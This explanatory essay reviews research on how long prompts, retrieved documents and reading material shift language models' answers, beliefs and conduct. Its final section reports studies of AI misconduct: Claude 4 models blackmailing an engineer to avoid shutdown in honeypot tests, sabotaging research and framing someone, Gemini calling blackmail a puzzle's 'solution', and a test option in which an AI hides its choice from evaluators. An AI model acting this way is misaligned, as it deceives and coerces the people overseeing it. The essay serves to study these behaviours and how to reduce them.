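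At its limit of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini found 89% of the facts. An instruction to indicate when the answer was not in the text cut this to 72%, because the model began to answer that facts were missing when they were present. The same instruction reduced invented answers, so a developer has to decide which error is worse. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also report that scattering facts through the text can make accuracy collapse, but this result is less certain because they ran only one quiz of each kind for each arrangement.

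Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that length alone is now less of a problem than length combined with a difficult task. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of connections hidden in other text. As the text grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test can't rule out a moderate decline. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on many basic tasks with about 128,000 tokens of text, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder.

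But the older weaknesses haven't disappeared. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy as inputs grew, even at lengths of a few thousand to about 20,000 tokens, and used evidence near the middle least. On the long online discussions in *LongSocialBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 with the full thread in its prompt and 66.7 when it also reasoned step by step. These models are all older or cheaper than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

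SagaScale suggests that such declines can have causes other than prompt length. Whole-book scores were 6.3 points lower on the full set of novels than on those of up to 128,000 tokens. But scores for simple retrieval also fell, by 6.8 points, even though its prompts always contained three short passages. Much of the decline must therefore come from harder questions or harder searches.

### When the text contradicts the model

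A recent book will sometimes contradict what a model learned in training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested which source models follow, using 225 facts that had changed after February 2026, such as football transfers, drug labels and company figures. The researchers gave seven model configurations the same search results and let them open the pages. On direct questions, the models gave the current answer 86% to 95% of the time.

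Many of the errors occurred when a model answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. These answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. In one test with ordinary web search, GPT-5.6 Luna said that Alex Chriss was still the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had received 18 results, opened none, and cited an old article on PayPal's site.

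That comparison doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because the models may have opened them for different kinds of question. A smaller experiment is more convincing. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport. When the researchers put the same page in the prompt, it accepted none. The much smaller Qwen3 8B made 16 errors in 49 when it had to find the page, and still made 8 when the page was in the prompt.

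Walters and colleagues then examined how the models rank the two answers internally, using prompts that stated a footballer's old club and also included a page naming the new one. When Qwen3 8B failed, the page had still influenced its calculation. The new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

The opposite error, trusting an outdated text, may be a greater risk for a library. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, assembled 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. They asked each model a question without a document, then gave it a document that had once been right. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without the document. Four open models abandoned 17% to 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and subject. The same four followed up-to-date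 documents 97% to 100% of the time.

Instructing the models to follow the document made the problem worse, raising the share of overturned answers from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. In 50 cases, the researchers changed only the date of the question, so that the document's advice was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models changed their answers only modestly. When the researchers also stated in the prompt when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in at least 47.

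The two studies suggest that models usually follow a full document in the prompt, whether or not it is current. The main exceptions are small models and prompts that also repeat the old claim. This matters even though all the books in the library are new. A travel guide published in March 2026 might recommend the Kelmouth ferry, and a search could return the guide without the history. An index note such as "ferry information valid until 9 July 2026" should help more than the guide's publication date.

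### Models that doubt the date

Some models have treated real news as fiction because it was more recent than their training data. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could search.

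Access to search did not fully solve the problem. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it called the news reports it had found a sign of "alternate reality or satire". It usually reached a sensible answer after much wasted reasoning. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer gave the model a factual newsletter about recent events in AI to edit, and the model treated it as fiction in its reasoning. A model that treated the Kelmouth history as fiction might edit it competently but leave its facts out of a travel plan.

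These are anecdotes about one model, but a controlled study suggests a cause. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured a model's "current year" both by asking directly and by inferring it from verb tense. A model whose current year is 2024 should be more likely to use "will be" than "was" in a sentence about 2025. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the year inferred from tense was, on average, within 10 months of the end of the training data.

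Fine-tuning easily changed the year models stated, but in only one of eight models did the verb tenses shift to imply the intended year. A model can therefore give the right date and still process a book from 2026 partly as if it described the future. This may explain why a date in the system prompt does not always remove the confusion.

A model can also deny recent events because it doesn't search. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told a reporter from *Wired* that the capture had not happened. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the error came from how ChatGPT decides when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. For questions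 about the library, a developer can avoid this error by having the software search every time.

### Eight books or a thousand

Eight of the library's books fit in a million-token window, with 40,000 tokens left for the question and the reply. GPT-6 Astra's input limit allows only seven, and only six would fit with Anthropic's newer tokenizer. The table compares a prompt of eight books with search over all 1,000.

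| Question | Eight books in full | Search over 1,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| When did the last ferry leave Kelmouth? | Yes, if the history is among the eight | Yes |
| How do events in chapter 3 of the history explain those in chapter 20? | Yes, if the history is among the eight | Sometimes, after several searches |
| Do these eight books disagree about why small ports declined? | Probably | In part |
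| Which books in the library mention Kelmouth? | Only among the eight | Yes, with a keyword search |
| How many of the 1,000 books are hostile to road building? | No | No |

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, reading seven full books to answer one question would cost $16.80. Eight searches that return three passages each would cost about 55 cents, even though each step sends the earlier passages again. The searches would also cover the other 993 books.

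But SagaScale and *MEMENTO* required searching only one book, and searching 1,000 is harder. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the question better than the right one does. In a single book, the right passage would almost always rank first. In the library, about 23 others would rank above it, and a system that takes the top three would miss it. This is unlikely if the question includes a rare name such as Kelmouth, but a question about "the captain's quarrel with his brother" could match scenes in dozens of novels.

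Combining the two arrangements often makes more sense. The software can search the whole library for the most relevant book, then put that book in the prompt in full. For the Kelmouth history, the input would cost about $1.20, and the model could connect the early chapters with the late ones.

Neither search nor a single prompt can count the books hostile to road building, because the answer depends on all of them and many may never state a position in a single passage. The developer could instead give the model one book at a time and ask for a 200-token note on the book's attitude to roads. One pass through the library would cost $1,200 and produce 200,000 tokens of notes, which fit easily in one window. The notes would cover only what the developer had asked about, so a later question about attitudes to railways would require another pass.

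## How reading material shifts a model's opinions and actions

A book in the prompt can change which side a model takes as well as which facts it can state. In one experiment, six models reversed between 7% and 27% of their answers to political questions after reading works of political thought. Some reversals were probably chance, because a model does not always give the same answer twice, but several books changed the answers much more than chance plausibly could. Newer models still lean towards whichever side supplies most of their reading.

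### Asking before and after a book

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 51 survey questions, each a choice between two statements, such as one supporting and one opposing stricter gun control laws. A model answered the questions, read a work by a political or historical figure, summarised it, and answered again. The texts were at most 80,000 words long, a little less than one of the library's books. Seven of the 14 works lean conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven lean progressive, such as the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. In a separate condition, the model received only the title and researched the work on the web.

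The table shows how often a model's stated belief or its choice of action changed.

| Model | Beliefs, after reading | Beliefs, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
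| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

Stated beliefs changed less after research in every model. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, so the models read much less of each work. Small differences between models mean little, because the averages do not all match the paper's results for individual books, which average 10.4% for GPT-5's beliefs and 32.5% for Grok's actions.

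The paper's most striking figures come from a different test, in which GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debating another model, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. The models discussed moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety questions, in cases where they had disagreed at the start. These figures measure the effect of ten rounds of argument with an opponent, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a book.

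Conservative works had a larger effect than progressive ones. On average, Claude reversed 27% of its answers after reading a conservative work and 9% after a progressive one. Grok reversed 34% and 20%, respectively. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' starting positions, which were mostly progressive. GPT-5, for example, initially gave the conservative answer to only 22% of the questions, so reading a progressive work could reverse few of its answers.

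### What the models did

To measure behaviour, the researchers either asked a model what it would do in a situation or gave it a task with simulated tools. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had tools to list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. It denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing. The judge model, GPT-5-mini, classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. That is a generous inference, since an official who favoured open borders might also turn away someone without papers.

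Beliefs and actions often changed at different rates. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its actions. *The malleable mind* (Geng, AIhub, 2026) describes an agent that makes different choices while denying that its position has changed. Geng and colleagues suggest that actions also depend on task demands and safety constraints.

For some models, the changes may be ordinary variation between attempts rather than an effect of the reading. Gemini's actions changed in 23% to 33% of scenarios after each of the 14 works, whatever their politics, and at a similar rate after research. The similarity of these rates suggests that Gemini's actions vary between attempts regardless of what it reads. Grok's actions did depend on its reading, changing in 48% of scenarios after conservative works and 17% after progressive ones.

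### Longer reading

Geng and colleagues also varied how much the models read, giving four models the first 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Reading more of the conservative works, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, generally reversed more of the models' answers. The progressive works, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, usually shifted answers early in the reading or not at all.

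This is weak evidence that length itself matters. The researchers chose works that had already produced visible changes, and a longer extract covers more subjects. *Mandate for Leadership* is a set of policy proposals, so each new chapter may address survey questions that earlier ones did not. A fairer test would compare 80,000 tokens of varied argument with 80,000 tokens that repeat the first 5,000.

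### How much is ordinary variation

Geng and colleagues do not report how often the models changed their answers when they had read nothing in between. If a model chooses one of two answers with probability p each time, independently, then:

probability that two answers differ = 2p(1 − p)

A model that gives its preferred answer 95% of the time would therefore appear to change its mind on 9.5% of questions without reading anything. The paper tests whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero, and AIhub cites such tests as evidence that the shifts are "not noise but systematic". But a share can't be negative, so with enough questions any variation would pass the test.

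In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with statements containing stereotypes. Over three identical requests, the answer changed in 6.3% of cases, which works out at about 4% for any two requests. This gives a rough baseline for how often answers change when the request stays the same. Answers might change more often in ordinary use, because the models were set to vary their output as little as possible.

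The research condition also serves as an unplanned control. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its beliefs after research, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 31% it changed after *Mandate for Leadership*. Claude changed about as many beliefs after progressive books (9%) as after research (11%), so this comparison gives no reason to think those books affected it.

The direction of the changes provides another check, because chance should move answers equally in both directions. After reading conservative works, GPT-5 reversed 15% of its answers, with a net shift of 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions. This means that about 11% of its answers moved towards those positions and 4% moved away from them. Reading therefore has a real effect, but the headline percentages include some changes that would have happened anyway.

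### Three explanations for a shift

When a model changes its answer after reading a text, the change may be justified because the text contains good evidence. The model may instead be imitating the author, or it may have no firm position and adopt whatever view is in the prompt.

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should move a reader:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | claim is true) / P(text | claim is false)

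Suppose the Kelmouth history argues that the county should have subsidised the ferry. An angry local author might have written most of the book whether or not a subsidy made sense, so the book's indignation should barely change how likely a model thinks it is that one did. The passenger figures could change that a good deal. Most of the 14 political works are also famous enough that the models had probably trained on them, or on detailed accounts of them, so rereading Burke should give a model little new evidence about gun control.

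Geng and colleagues tested the role of evidence by removing the sentences most closely related to each survey question, using six works and ten questions. Grok reversed 90% of its answers after reading complete conservative works, 90% after reading them without the 200 most relevant sentences, and 77% after reading only the ten most relevant sentences. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. That may be right, but 200 sentences are only about a twentieth of an 80,000-word work, and the rest could contain plenty of argument. Each percentage comes from 30 answers, so the difference between 77% and 90% could also be chance.

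Other results are better explained by imitation. The reading prompt asked each model to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", and the summary was still in the context window when the model answered the questions. After three of the conservative works, Grok's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 moved an average of 54 to 56 points away from its original side, equivalent to moving from one end of the scale to the other on more than half of the questions. Someone speaking for the author might shift that much, but a thoughtful reader rarely would after one book.

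Rewording a question can be enough to change a model's opinion. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Seven open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of question pairs, and three closed models did so in 4.2%. The terms are not exact synonyms, but they give hardly any evidence about policy. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that long first-person stories also changed models' answers, making them more cynical, hostile and emotionally detached.

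There is also evidence that text can change a model's answers without persuading it. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added statement was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer, though neither should have given the model a reason to change a correct answer.

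Grok's large shifts after reading conservative books seem most likely to come from imitation, and Gemini's changing actions from instability. Existing experiments can't settle this, but a researcher could by asking a model each question 20 times in fresh sessions, and 20 times after it reads each of several texts of equal length. The table shows what each explanation predicts for questions about ferry subsidies.

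| Text before the question | Updating on evidence | Imitating the author | No stable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kelmouth history's facts and arguments in neutral prose | Same shift as the original book | Little shift | Answers vary more, in no consistent direction |
| The same author, equally indignant, on unrelated subjects | Little shift | Similar shift to the original book | Answers vary more |
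| An unrelated technical manual | No shift | No shift | Answers vary more |
| The original book, with a note that its figures are invented | Much smaller shift | Shift remains | Answers vary more |

With 51 questions and 20 answers to each, the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points. A model might well show all three effects, and the comparison would then estimate the size of each.

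### Earlier judgments in the same session

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used repeated answers of this kind to study a simpler influence, a model's own earlier verdicts. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. They judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. Those verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit repeated every condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 requests.

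The majority answer differed from the fresh one in 15.3% of comparisons. Unlike the effect of the conservative books, this effect did not grow with length. Fifty earlier verdicts had the same average effect as five, and five one-sided verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the beginning, at the end or scattered through a conversation of 50. However, in a test of token probabilities in Llama 3.2 3B, the shift continued to grow after five verdicts.

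The two findings are compatible. A series of verdicts repeats one signal, which a model may pick up almost immediately, whereas a book keeps adding new subjects and arguments. But Geng and colleagues did not separate length from content, so length itself may have no effect in either case.

The direction of Temkit's effect is less certain than its size. Temkit reports that histories pushed answers towards "no" overall, even when the earlier verdicts were evenly split. But by the paper's formula, a negative score after mostly "no" verdicts means that "no" became less common. In a separate test on two models, both kinds of one-sided history made "yes" more likely. The study is better evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones than that models follow them.

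Temkit also replaced the earlier verdicts with simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Irrelevant text may therefore account for a sizeable part of the effect in a small model, so any test of a book's influence should include a neutral text of equal length.

Answers shifted roughly twice as much on items that a model answered inconsistently in fresh conversations as on items that it always answered the same way. Political positions also differ in firmness. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues in up to five ways, including adding an argument for the opposite side, adding arguments for both sides, and using another language. The model's position stayed the same in 118 of 216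 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini was the most consistent, changing on only five issues, although its larger relative Grok 4 shifted most in the reading experiment. Adding a short argument to a question may test something quite different from having a model read a whole book.

### Balanced reading

A developer can reduce one-sided influence by choosing what the model reads. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They added true documents to a searchable collection, either all supporting a position or all opposing it. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered from five of the documents the search returned. The score in the table runs from −1 (every answer opposes the position) to +1 (every answer supports it). On average, the added documents made up 18.9% of the collection's documents arguing for or against each position.

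| What the model received | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with a warning about one-sided material | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two documents for, two against, one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The balanced set, with the warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Chance can't explain the first row, because opposite documents produced opposite results on the same questions. The shift grew steadily with the share of one-sided documents and was detectable at 6.4%. The warning did little alone, since it doesn't add the missing arguments. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Maverick also shifted towards the views in the added documents, and combining balanced documents with the warning brought the shift close to zero in all four.

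These scores overstate how easily the models' opinions change, because the prompt told them to answer using only the retrieved documents. A model that faithfully reported one-sided documents was following its instructions. Equal numbers of documents on each side suit only open questions. One correct timetable would be better than two documents for and two against when the question is whether the Kelmouth ferry still runs.

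The effect of reading order is less well understood. Temkit recommends alternating items that are likely to get different verdicts, but when this advice was tested, alternating moved answers further than sorting did from those given in fresh conversations. "No" verdicts rose steadily through the sorted list, but the list ran from good items to bad ones, so accurate judging would have produced the same rise. Geng and colleagues did not test two opposing books in succession. Temkit's first recommendation, using a fresh conversation for each judgment that matters, is safer.

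### When memory carries over

Without a memory feature, a shift caused by reading ends with the session. Geng and colleagues questioned the models immediately after the reading and did not measure how long the shifts lasted. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers 10 to 50 sessions per user, but it tests how well a model tracks the user's changing opinions, not whether the model's own opinions persist.

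Stored notes can influence later actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or thrift, and then set them professional tasks to which those traits did not apply. The models still adjusted their tool settings to suit the traits. The rate of worsened settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, and the problem persisted in three widely used memory systems. A saved summary of a one-sided book might have a similar effect, especially if it preserved the author's tone.

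*ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with models from ten organisations and found that compaction, which shortens the conversation history, did not reliably restore an assistant's usual manner. Inserting a single example exchange did restore it, but also made models more compliant in general, so it was not a specific remedy for drift. The study measured the manner of the replies, not the opinions in them.

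For the library, a developer could measure how long a shift lasts by having the model read the Kelmouth history, save its usual notes, and answer the ferry questions again after one, ten and fifty more sessions. Repeating the test with the notes deleted would show how much of any remaining shift came from them.

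## How texts about AI change a model's conduct

Texts about AI may affect a model's conduct more directly than a political book can affect its answers about politics, because a model that answers as an AI assistant is playing the kind of character that texts about AI describe. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it works against them, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training a model on many accounts of misaligned AI makes it more likely to misbehave.

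Experiments published in 2026 support the claim that accounts of good or bad conduct by AI systems can change which actions a model chooses in tests. There is much less evidence that science fiction causes the misconduct of today's assistants.

### Where the idea came from

A model that has only been pretrained has no settled character as an assistant. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a system would do, based on everything it has learned about AI. Its training text includes film villains such as HAL 9000 and research papers about models that deceive their testers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to essays by Joe Carlsmith, Alex Turner and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist. Training on archaic bird names may have worked in a similar way.

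Aaron Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, guessed that a training set of a trillion words might contain a billion words of fiction about AI, with the AI misbehaving in about 70% of it. The other 300 million words, in which the AI is friendly, would fill 3,000 books of 100,000 words, and he estimated that a model could write that much again for about $7,000. If a model's chance of acting like a villain equaled the share of this fiction in which the AI misbehaves, doubling the friendly fiction would cut that chance from 70% to 54%. Many other clues affect a real model's character, so this calculation only illustrates the reasoning.

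The idea has since reached a wider audience. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) worries about the thousands of frightening stories, novels and film scripts about AI that models have trained on.

### Reasons for doubt

Silverbook guesses that fiction about AI makes up only a thousandth of the training text. Developers also design post-training to shape the assistant's character, so it might override what a model learned from novels.

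Misconduct has other possible causes. A model trained to finish tasks may learn that deceiving a supervisor helps it finish them, even if its training text contained no deceptive robots. A model may also misjudge the purpose of a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* cites research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case, Gemini described blackmail in its written reasoning as the puzzle's "solution". If this is common, some apparent misconduct comes from models trying to solve what they take to be a puzzle or win what they take to be a contest.

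Researchers can't learn how texts about AI change a model's conduct by studying finished models, because these have all trained on fiction about AI along with everything else. They need to compare models whose training data differs only in its text about AI.

### Pretraining with different texts about AI

Tice and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text. One version used ordinary text. For another, the researchers used keyword lists to remove nearly all discussion of AI. Other versions trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text.

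To score the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow either the developers' goals or the system's own values, while hiding the latter choice from evaluators. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four prompt formats and both orders of the options. A model that guessed at random would score about 50%.

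The table gives scores before post-training on 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts and 1,503 based on a textbook. The last column gives scores on the article and podcast questions after post-training, with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in training | Articles | Textbook | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
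| Nearly all removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Misconduct added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misconduct added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Misconduct added after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Good conduct added after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

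The paper's best-known result is that adding documents about good conduct throughout training cut the score on article questions from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about misconduct throughout raised that score by only 6 points and left the textbook score almost unchanged, which seems to favour the sceptics. But misconduct documents had a much larger effect late in training. After midtraining, the researchers trained some models on another billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. When those documents were about misconduct, the model chose the misaligned action almost three-quarters of the time.

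The models with these late additions also give the cleanest comparison, because they started from the same pretrained weights as the ordinary model, while the versions with documents added throughout came from separate training runs. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, but differences as large as 45% against 1% or 74% are very unlikely to be due to chance.

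The effect of removing text about AI is harder to interpret. The ordinary model's 45% is close to chance, and this model also had the strongest bias towards options in a particular position. Averaging over both orders of the options pulls a position-biased model's score towards 50%. Part of the 14-point gap between the two models may therefore reflect the filtered model's weaker position bias rather than better conduct.

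The filter also removed much technical writing about machine learning along with the stories of treacherous machines. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data in total, and the researchers replaced what was removed by repeating other text. The experiment therefore can't show how much fiction contributed. The synthetic documents can't show this either, because they mix science fiction and film plots with news articles, lectures and research papers.

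### How closely the documents resembled the test

The researchers used the test questions to produce the synthetic documents. For each article question, they had other language models write an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI system faced a similar situation and chose the aligned action. The documents also explained why the system avoided the alternative. A low score on these questions is a good result, but it may partly reflect training on close variations of them.

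The textbook questions are a fairer test because no documents were based on them. Scores on those questions fell just as sharply, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the textbook questions cover many of the same dangers, such as deception and power-seeking, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same format. In the paper's examples, the aligned option often includes a drawback, introduced by a phrase such as "even though". A model could learn to recognize this kind of choice without becoming more trustworthy when the danger is less obvious.

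Other tests suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Documents about good conduct lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but hardly changed broad traits such as extraversion. Most of the personality differences disappeared after post-training. The documents also did not protect the models from later harmful training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all versions started to give misaligned answers on other subjects.

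### What remained after post-training

The researchers fine-tuned every version on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. More than half of the original gap remained after this training. With the system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model scored 34% and the version with good conduct added throughout scored 9%. Without it, the scores were 35% and 13%.

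Post-training also made some models worse. The version that trained on good conduct after midtraining rose from 1% to 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since the safety examples in post-training mostly concern harmful requests from users, not AI systems that might seek power. But the model with misconduct added throughout fell from 51% to 21%, below the ordinary model. They suggest that early training on bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. That doesn't explain why the models with late additions stayed above 40%.

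It is unclear whether these differences would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial assistant, because the study did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now standard. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, two open models of similar size, scored 8% and 13% with the same prompt, although their developers had not added these documents. GPT-5.2 scored below 1%. Ordinary training can therefore bring scores on this test as low as the added documents did, and the test is too easy to show whether a leading model would benefit from them.

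The added documents modestly reduced the model's other abilities. Its average score over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added documents about good conduct throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. The largest losses were 11 points each on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, and ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The version trained with documents about misconduct throughout also lost 3 points on average and 12 on PIQA, so the good conduct itself is an unlikely cause. The synthetic text, the order of the training data or chance could each account for some of the loss.

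### Five thousand novels and forty thousand stories

Aaron Silverbook and his collaborators at Hyperstition AI used about $5,000 from ACX Grants to generate 5,000 novels with a helpful AI character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the AI companion never turns evil. They borrowed existing plots because models were bad at ending stories. About 2,000 novels used plots from AI assistants' summaries of popular public-domain works, and the other 3,000 used plots from an online collection. The team also assigned each novel three random storytelling conventions for variety.

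Tice and colleagues tested a version of the novels that came to 881 million tokens, or roughly 660 million words. That is over seven times the size of the library of 1,000 books and more than twice Silverbook's guess at the total length of all existing fiction about well-behaved AI.

A later corpus used an approach that Turner and a colleague had proposed, which was to invent a benevolent, angel-like being with no earlier reputation rather than try to outweigh the stories about bad AI. The developer would train a model on stories about the being and then state in the system prompt that the model was such a being. The team generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Song dynasty China. Each illustrated three principles from the document that Anthropic uses to describe Claude's intended character. Tice and colleagues used 28,872 of the stories, with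 a new token as the being's name so that it would carry no associations from other text.

The researchers added each collection to the midtraining of models whose training text had been filtered to remove discussion of AI. Both collections did much worse than the targeted documents, which lowered the misalignment score on article questions to 2.3% in the same setting. The paper calls the fiction results negative and presents them only in a chart. When the prompt told the model it was an angelic being like those in the stories, the stories about such beings did lower misalignment compared with the ordinary, unfiltered model. But filtering alone had already lowered the score from 45% to 31%, so some of that difference is due to the filtering rather than the stories.

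Silverbook's progress report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the same outcome mildly positive. The outcome still made him more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape character, and he now expects dense, repetitive statements to work better. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, while the targeted documents dealt almost entirely with how an AI system should act in situations like those on the test.

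The experiment did not separate these two advantages. A fair comparison would present the same decisions once as stories and once as reports, with the same number of tokens in each. It would also test everyday conduct, since a novel about a loyal companion might make a model more patient with a confused user without affecting its choices about successor systems. The published results for fiction cover only models before post-training.

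### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with stories. The study was part of Anthropic's work on a failure in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used the blackmail test and two others, which involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they offer a tempting chance to misbehave.

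They concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap because it consisted mostly of conversations, whereas in the honeypots the model acted on its own with software tools. Without relevant safety training, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way it had learned in pretraining to expect AI characters to behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI character was not called Claude, which fits this explanation because a different name makes the trained assistant character less relevant.

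The most obvious remedy was to train the model on cases like those in the test. The researchers generated thousands of new honeypots and kept only the responses in which the model did not misbehave. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct after training on different sets of responses.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, with the bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
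| Honeypots, with the bait declined for ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on responses that only avoided the misconduct a honeypot invited helped surprisingly little, while training on responses that explained why the misconduct was wrong helped a great deal. Training on examples of advice worked just as well with far less text, even though the user, not the AI system, faced the dilemma. The model trained on the advice examples also had the best overall score for misconduct in a broader automated assessment, where training on honeypots did not reduce misconduct.

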